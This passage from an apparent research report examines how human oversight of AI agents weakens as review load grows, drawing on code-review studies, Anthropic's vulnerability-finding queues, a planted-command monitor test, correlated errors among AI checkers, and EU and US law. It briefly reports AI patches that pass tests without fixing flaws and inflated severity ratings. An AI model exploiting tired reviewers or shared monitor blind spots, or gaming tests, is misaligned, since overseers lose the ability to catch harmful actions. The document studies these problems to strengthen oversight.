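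The target counted merged changes but not how well anyone had read them, which is the arrangement Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about. But He and colleagues found no decline in their quality measures. The share of changes that later had to be undone fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but a slow decline is still possible because the measures are coarse and miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also gave its staff unlimited AI tools and many new projects, so it is a favourable case.

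Surveys suggest that the pressure is widespread. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the rise moderate or significant. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 47% of reviewers found changes too large at least half the time, and 27% encountered subtly incorrect code that often. Interviewees responded by reviewing less deeply or looking only at the overall design. One described an email display fault that the team noticed only after merging the change. Reviewers who feel overloaded are probably more likely to answer such surveys, so these percentages may be too high.

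### Software flaws waiting for a person

AI systems can also find problems faster than people can confirm them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic has used its strongest models since April 2026 to look for security flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard.

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
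| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

At least three queues had formed. More than 31,000 candidate flaws had received no outside review. Thousands of confirmed flaws had not gone to maintainers through the reviewed route, partly for lack of capacity. Maintainers had not yet patched 4,458 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them.

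Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower count by the security firm VulnCheck, which went through Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. It found 217 marked as fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers and 193 still to be sent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 includes only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck itself sells vulnerability data. The 629 is the better estimate of repairs.

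*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by 22 May. The patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched has tripled from about 1,500.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November. VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first.

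Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. It now offers maintainers a scanner whose results they check themselves, which shortens Anthropic's queue but adds to theirs. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had gone through by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still awaited a verdict.

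Triage could help, but it needs a reliable way to tell which reports matter. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nine in ten reports are rated critical or high, the rating does little to help a volunteer decide where to start.

A well-staffed maintainer can handle a surge of bug reports. When Anthropic began testing the Firefox browser, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed it while people were validating and submitting the first flaw. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, asked Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating them first. It received 112 reports and fixed most of them in a single release.

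AI can also write the repairs, but people still have to check them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested two leading mid-2026 models on six serious flaws. The models often blocked only some of the attack routes, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

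### AI reviewers as relief

The strongest argument for AI reviewers is that many items would otherwise get no real review. One academic conference in 2026 received more than 23,000 papers and produced AI reviews of them within a day. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI review grew to cover 84% of changes while human review shrank, and the crude measures of quality held steady.

Anthropic's planted-command test also shows how little a tired person may add to an automated check. The check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The result might differ if people saw only the requests the check was unsure about. Auto mode partly does this by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people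 review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Programmers have reached a similar division of labour on their own. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers handed review to agents more than any other part of supervision, often for several rounds. They then checked the result themselves because, as one said, agents and humans "catch different types of errors". In a controlled study of 16 people, *ParallelPilot* (2026), an interface for running several coding agents at once, helped participants finish more tasks with less effort spent on tracking. But it did not increase their sense of control, and some felt they knew the code less well.

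Tools that ease reviewers' work can also attract more of it. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, treated GitHub's launch of its Copilot reviewer in February 2025 as a natural experiment. On GitHub, the largest site for open-source projects, a human maintainer still makes the final decision on each change. After projects adopted the AI reviewer, changes written by people went through faster, but submissions rose sharply and so did the maintainers' review workload. This resembles Lipsky's example of an expressway that filled up when engineers added lanes.

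Over time, people submitted fewer pull requests while automated accounts submitted more, and the automated accounts' pull requests were larger and took longer to merge. Most of the 119 automated accounts were older programs that follow fixed rules. Only 13 could count as AI agents, and they wrote 1.7% of all pull requests. Xu and colleagues therefore measured how an AI reviewer affects a queue filled by people and simple bots, before AI agents had begun to add to it in large numbers.

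## What the record predicts for human oversight of AI agents

Nearly all the studies of people who check AI agents date from 2026, and most come from software development. They usually measure what reviewers catch in a single session, and the longest covers one company for little more than two years. The administrative record spans decades, so it includes what happened to checks after budgets shrank and experienced staff left. It supports five predictions about human oversight of agents, some much more strongly than others.

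### Five predictions

As agents produce more, organisations will cut sampling and auditing before they cut output. The US government let states suspend their audits of unemployment payments just as claims tripled, and the Home Office raised its caseworkers' output targets while sampling a smaller share of their decisions. The evidence is fairly strong because different governments made the same choice for different reasons, but an agency that kept auditing through a surge would have attracted less notice. Some officials already argue that cuts make human review of AI unworkable. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at USDA, told a conference that "we just don't have the resources anymore". He would instead restrict what agents can touch and monitor them continuously. A customs official at the same event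 wanted to keep people in the loop. The prediction would be wrong if most organisations that expanded their use of agents increased their auditing hours in proportion, or slowed the agents when reviewers left.

The written rules will stay the same while the scrutiny behind them weakens. Of the five predictions, this one has the best causal evidence, because Huang's study of American appeal courts found that reversals fell in the two courts with caseload surges even though legal standards had not changed. A company may likewise keep its policy that a person approves every risky action while the time per approval shrinks to seconds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and warns that it can set in long before any failure gets through. The comparison with judges is imperfect, because an appeal judge who defers relies on a trial judge who has already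 heard the case, whereas an agent's reviewer is often the first person to look. A company can test directly whether scrutiny is holding up by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch as many on their busiest days as on quiet ones.

Overloaded reviewers will tend to choose whichever answer takes the least work, which for an agent's request is usually approval. Approving takes one click, while refusing means working out what the agent should do instead, and the person who set the task wants it finished. Reviewers also see the agent's proposal first, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The evidence is good where a refusal needs reasons and an approval does not, as with patents, where examiners granted far more applications when they had half the time. The evidence for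 a general rule is poor, because British asylum caseworkers under pressure produced unsound refusals as well as thinly supported grants. Letting unanswered requests expire after an hour would test the explanation, because tired reviewers should then start blocking harmless actions by neglect. If they kept approving dangerous ones at the old rate, saving effort would not be the reason.

Errors that a weak check lets through will become work for someone later in the process. Petitions to the federal courts rose fivefold after the Board of Immigration Appeals sped up, and benefit claims that British officials wrongly approved in 2020 could keep costing money for years. The evidence that later work increases is stronger than the evidence that errors cause the increase, since most of the growth in British asylum appeals came from a rise in the number of refusals rather than a change in their quality.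 With agents, the extra work would fall on the colleagues who repair faulty code or the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The best test so far, a study by He and colleagues, goes against the prediction, because the share of code changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly after human review declined. If that share, security incidents and repair time all stay level for another two years, the prediction fails for software.

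Hiring reviewers in a hurry will lower the quality of review for years. The main evidence is from the Home Office, whose decision scores had only partly recovered two years after the 2023 recruitment drive. This evidence is moderate at best, because other changes that year may explain part of the fall. Skill matters in checking agents' work, since advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed far more silent defects than beginners. But participants also improved after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, and a company can give new reviewers that kind of feedback every week. If people recruited in a rush matched their experienced colleagues within three or four months, this prediction would be too pessimistic.

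### Five reviewers and 3,000 items

Suppose a company has five people who each review agents' work for six hours a day, and reading one item properly takes three minutes.

5 × 6 × 60 ÷ 3 = 600 items a day

If the agents produce 3,000 items, the team can read 20% of them in full or spend 36 seconds on each. The team would need 25 reviewers to read them all in full.

Suppose that 60 of the 3,000 items are harmful and that a full reading catches 90% of the harmful items it covers. A random 600 would contain about 12 of them, and the team would stop about 11. Glancing at every item for 36 seconds would stop more only if it caught over 18% of the harmful ones. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of planted commands, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Both rates are below 18%, and these reviewers would each see 600 items a day, though glances may work better on simple items.

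A filter that ranks items by risk changes the result more than anything else the team could do with the same hours. In the table, the 600 items ranked riskiest contain 80% of the harmful ones if the filter is good and 10% if it is bad.

| What the team reads | Harmful items included | Harmful items stopped, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 at random | 12 | 11 |
| All 3,000, for 36 seconds each | 60 | 3 to 8 |
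| 600 that a good filter ranks riskiest | 48 | 43 |
| 600 that a bad filter ranks riskiest | 6 | 5 |
| 500 from the good filter, 100 at random from the rest | 41 | 37 |
| 500 from the bad filter, 100 at random from the rest | 7 | 6 |

The bad filter does worse than chance, and the team's own figures would give little warning. A manager who saw the daily catch fall from 43 to 5 might conclude that the agents had improved. Checking the 100 random items guards against this mistake, though it means about six fewer catches a day while the filter works. If the filter fails, the random items turn up about ten harmful items a week instead of four, which is enough to reveal the problem within a week or two.

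Filters can fail because people disagree about what is risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes and label 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard cases. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 safe. An automatic guard that scored the same actions for risk could catch every dangerous one only by also referring nearly all the safe ones to a person.

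Referring every action to a human can let more dangerous actions through if reviewers tire. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guard referred every action, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it referred 72% of actions. The simulation's result depends on assumed fatigue, and Yan's experiment, in which fewer prompts did not make people more careful, is a reason for doubt. Still, a company could measure how its own reviewers' reliability changes as they do more reviews, and each person on the five-person team would be doing 120 a day.

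### How far agents resemble cases

A company can pause a coding agent without anyone going hungry, but a benefit office cannot turn away a surge of claims. The agent's log also lets a reviewer reconstruct what it did, whereas a caseworker who rushes a home visit leaves little record of it. An organisation can lose these advantages. If an agency has replaced its caseworkers with agents, it can pause the agents only by letting claims pile up. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that overseers may gradually lose the skills they need to judge the work, which would also make it harder for them to take it over.

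The volume of agents' work depends on spending rather than public need. A recession doesn't increase the number of coding agents, so a company that overloads its reviewers has chosen to do so. That makes overload easier to prevent in principle, but a company with an output target, like the one He and colleagues studied, may not want to prevent it. However, agents that process applications from the public would face surges, as caseworkers do.

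A small random sample is more useful for checking twenty copies of one agent than for checking twenty caseworkers, because the copies may all make the same mistake in every case that triggers it, while caseworkers make different ones. If all the copies misread a rule that affects 1% of the 3,000 daily items, a daily sample of 100 has a 64% chance of including an example on the first day and more than a 99% chance within five days. Once a reviewer finds the mistake, one correction fixes every copy, and reviewers can use the logs to identify earlier items to recheck. The danger is that the reviewer shares the misunderstanding, as Michigan's examiners did when they averaged wages the same way the computer did.

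When an AI agent makes an error, often no claimant is there to appeal. If a reviewer wrongly refuses a request, the user notices at once, but if the reviewer wrongly approves deleting a backup, nobody may notice until someone needs it. In Prendergast's terms, complaints reach the reviewer from only one side, so a company has to check approved actions itself to find the wrongful ones. When agents decide benefit claims, claimants can appeal, although few of the people Michigan accused of fraud did.

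Other AI systems can do part of the checking, which no benefit office could count on in 2008. How much this helps depends on whether the checkers miss the same things. If two checkers miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = *p₁p₂* + ρ√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.25, together they miss 3.25%. The second checker still catches about two-thirds of the errors the first one misses, but a company that assumed independence would underestimate the errors that get past both by a factor of about three.

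The figure of 0.25 comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), a study in which 15 openly available models judged true and false statements. Both models in a pair accepted about 13% of the false ones. Pairing models from different developers lowered the correlation but barely changed the share of false statements that both accepted (8.9%, against 9.8% for models from the same family, under one method of reading the models' internal states). It is better to choose a more accurate checker than a less closely related one. The models judged fixed statements, and errors may overlap more when one model checks what another has written.

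Better models may also make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that errors overlap more among more capable models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecast errors of models from three leading companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Those models are no longer current, but the trend among more capable models gives no reason to expect their successors to differ more from one another.

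Gorbett and colleagues also offer a test that takes little effort and needs no answer key. An overseer asks each checker whether an action stays within the user's request and, separately, whether it goes beyond it. If a checker answers yes to both, one of those answers must be wrong. For text answers, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors the checkers shared. It misses any case in which both checkers confidently give the same wrong answer, and a checker trained to be consistent will make mostly errors of that kind.

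### Safeguards that agencies have tried

Reserving one of the five reviewers for random samples would mean 120 fewer ordinary readings a day and would cover 4% of the agents' output, twice the Home Office's current share. Reserving staff for audits has failed before. In 2020 the unemployment auditors left to process claims, and a company in a rush will have the same reason to reassign its auditors. In SNAP the reviewers kept auditing, but they worked for states that stood to lose money from the errors they found, and outside checks exposed the distortion only after years of misleading rates. Audit staff therefore need a manager outside the unit with the output target and a rule against reassigning them.

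Caseload limits are expensive, because the company would need 20 more reviewers to read everything at three minutes an item. The evidence that such limits make children safer is thin, and an agency can meet them on paper by closing reports without investigating them, as Arizona's staff did. Agents can also pack more work into each item, which gives reviewers more to read without raising the item count. The limit would therefore have to count something closer to reading time, such as lines changed or actions taken.

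Limiting intake is harsh when people are waiting, as they were at the New York welfare office that shut its doors at noon. For agents, the main drawback is the company's lost output, as much as 2,400 items a day in this example. How tight the limit must be depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone, yet people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability target. Reviewers who can read 600 items a day could therefore support about 1,530 items a day from the first system and 2,030 from the second. The limit should fall automatically when reviewers leave, by 120 readings for each person in the example. If managers set it by hand, the one with the output target will eventually raise it.

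Published quality scores take little staff time to produce. If the company planted 20 known errors a day among the items under review, reading them would take one reviewer an hour. In a month of 20 working days the team would see 400, enough to measure a 90% catch rate to within about three points. Published scores are not a reliable check when the publisher can redefine success, as the Home Office did with its "correct" decisions. A company could do the same by planting easier errors. An outside body should choose the planted errors and define what counts as a catch before the first results come in.

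Penalties for error have the worst record of the five. In SNAP they gave states a reason to explain away errors and deny benefits to eligible families. Fining a company for each harmful action that its reviewers approve would give it a reason not to look for such actions. Reviewers who feared blame might also refuse harmless requests until users switched the prompts off. Penalties make sense only alongside an independent sample that counts wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals.

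An independent sample and an automatic limit on intake fit agents best of these measures. Only the sample shows whether the others are working, and limiting intake does far less harm here than it did in a welfare office.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal duty of human oversight, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that help decide benefit and asylum claims, but not most coding agents. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep logs for at least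 six months.

Neither article sets a minimum time per review, a maximum caseload or a ratio of reviewers to output. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The only headcount is in Article 14, which requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. European or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

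A lawyer could argue that an overseer with 36 seconds per item lacks "necessary support", or that such oversight isn't effective. The argument is sound, but it would be hard to enforce the rules on that basis. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) analyse how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers, and how hard it is to enforce a duty to make overseers aware of that bias. The provider must make this awareness possible, while the deployer decides how many items each person reviews.

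These duties do not apply yet either. The rules for high-risk uses such as benefits and asylum start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced the delay. It left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but softened the duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it, and now have to take measures that support this. Technical standards could still specify workloads, and companies that follow the official ones are presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

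In the United States, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Decisions about federal benefits are presumed to be high-impact. Agencies must test such systems, train the people who operate them, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer timely human review to people adversely affected. They must also assess the costs and expected savings, but they do not have to state how many reviewers they need or how long each should spend.

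These duties may apply to few systems. FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline of 3 April 2026, and found that some had reclassified systems and a few appeared to have missed it. The Department of Health and Human Services classed two of its nearly 450 uses of AI as high-impact, FedScoop reports, although the published information doesn't show whether it misclassified any. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI tools that support the evaluation of job applicants probably aren't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

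The guidance also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement that would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. An agency is most likely to argue this during a caseload surge.
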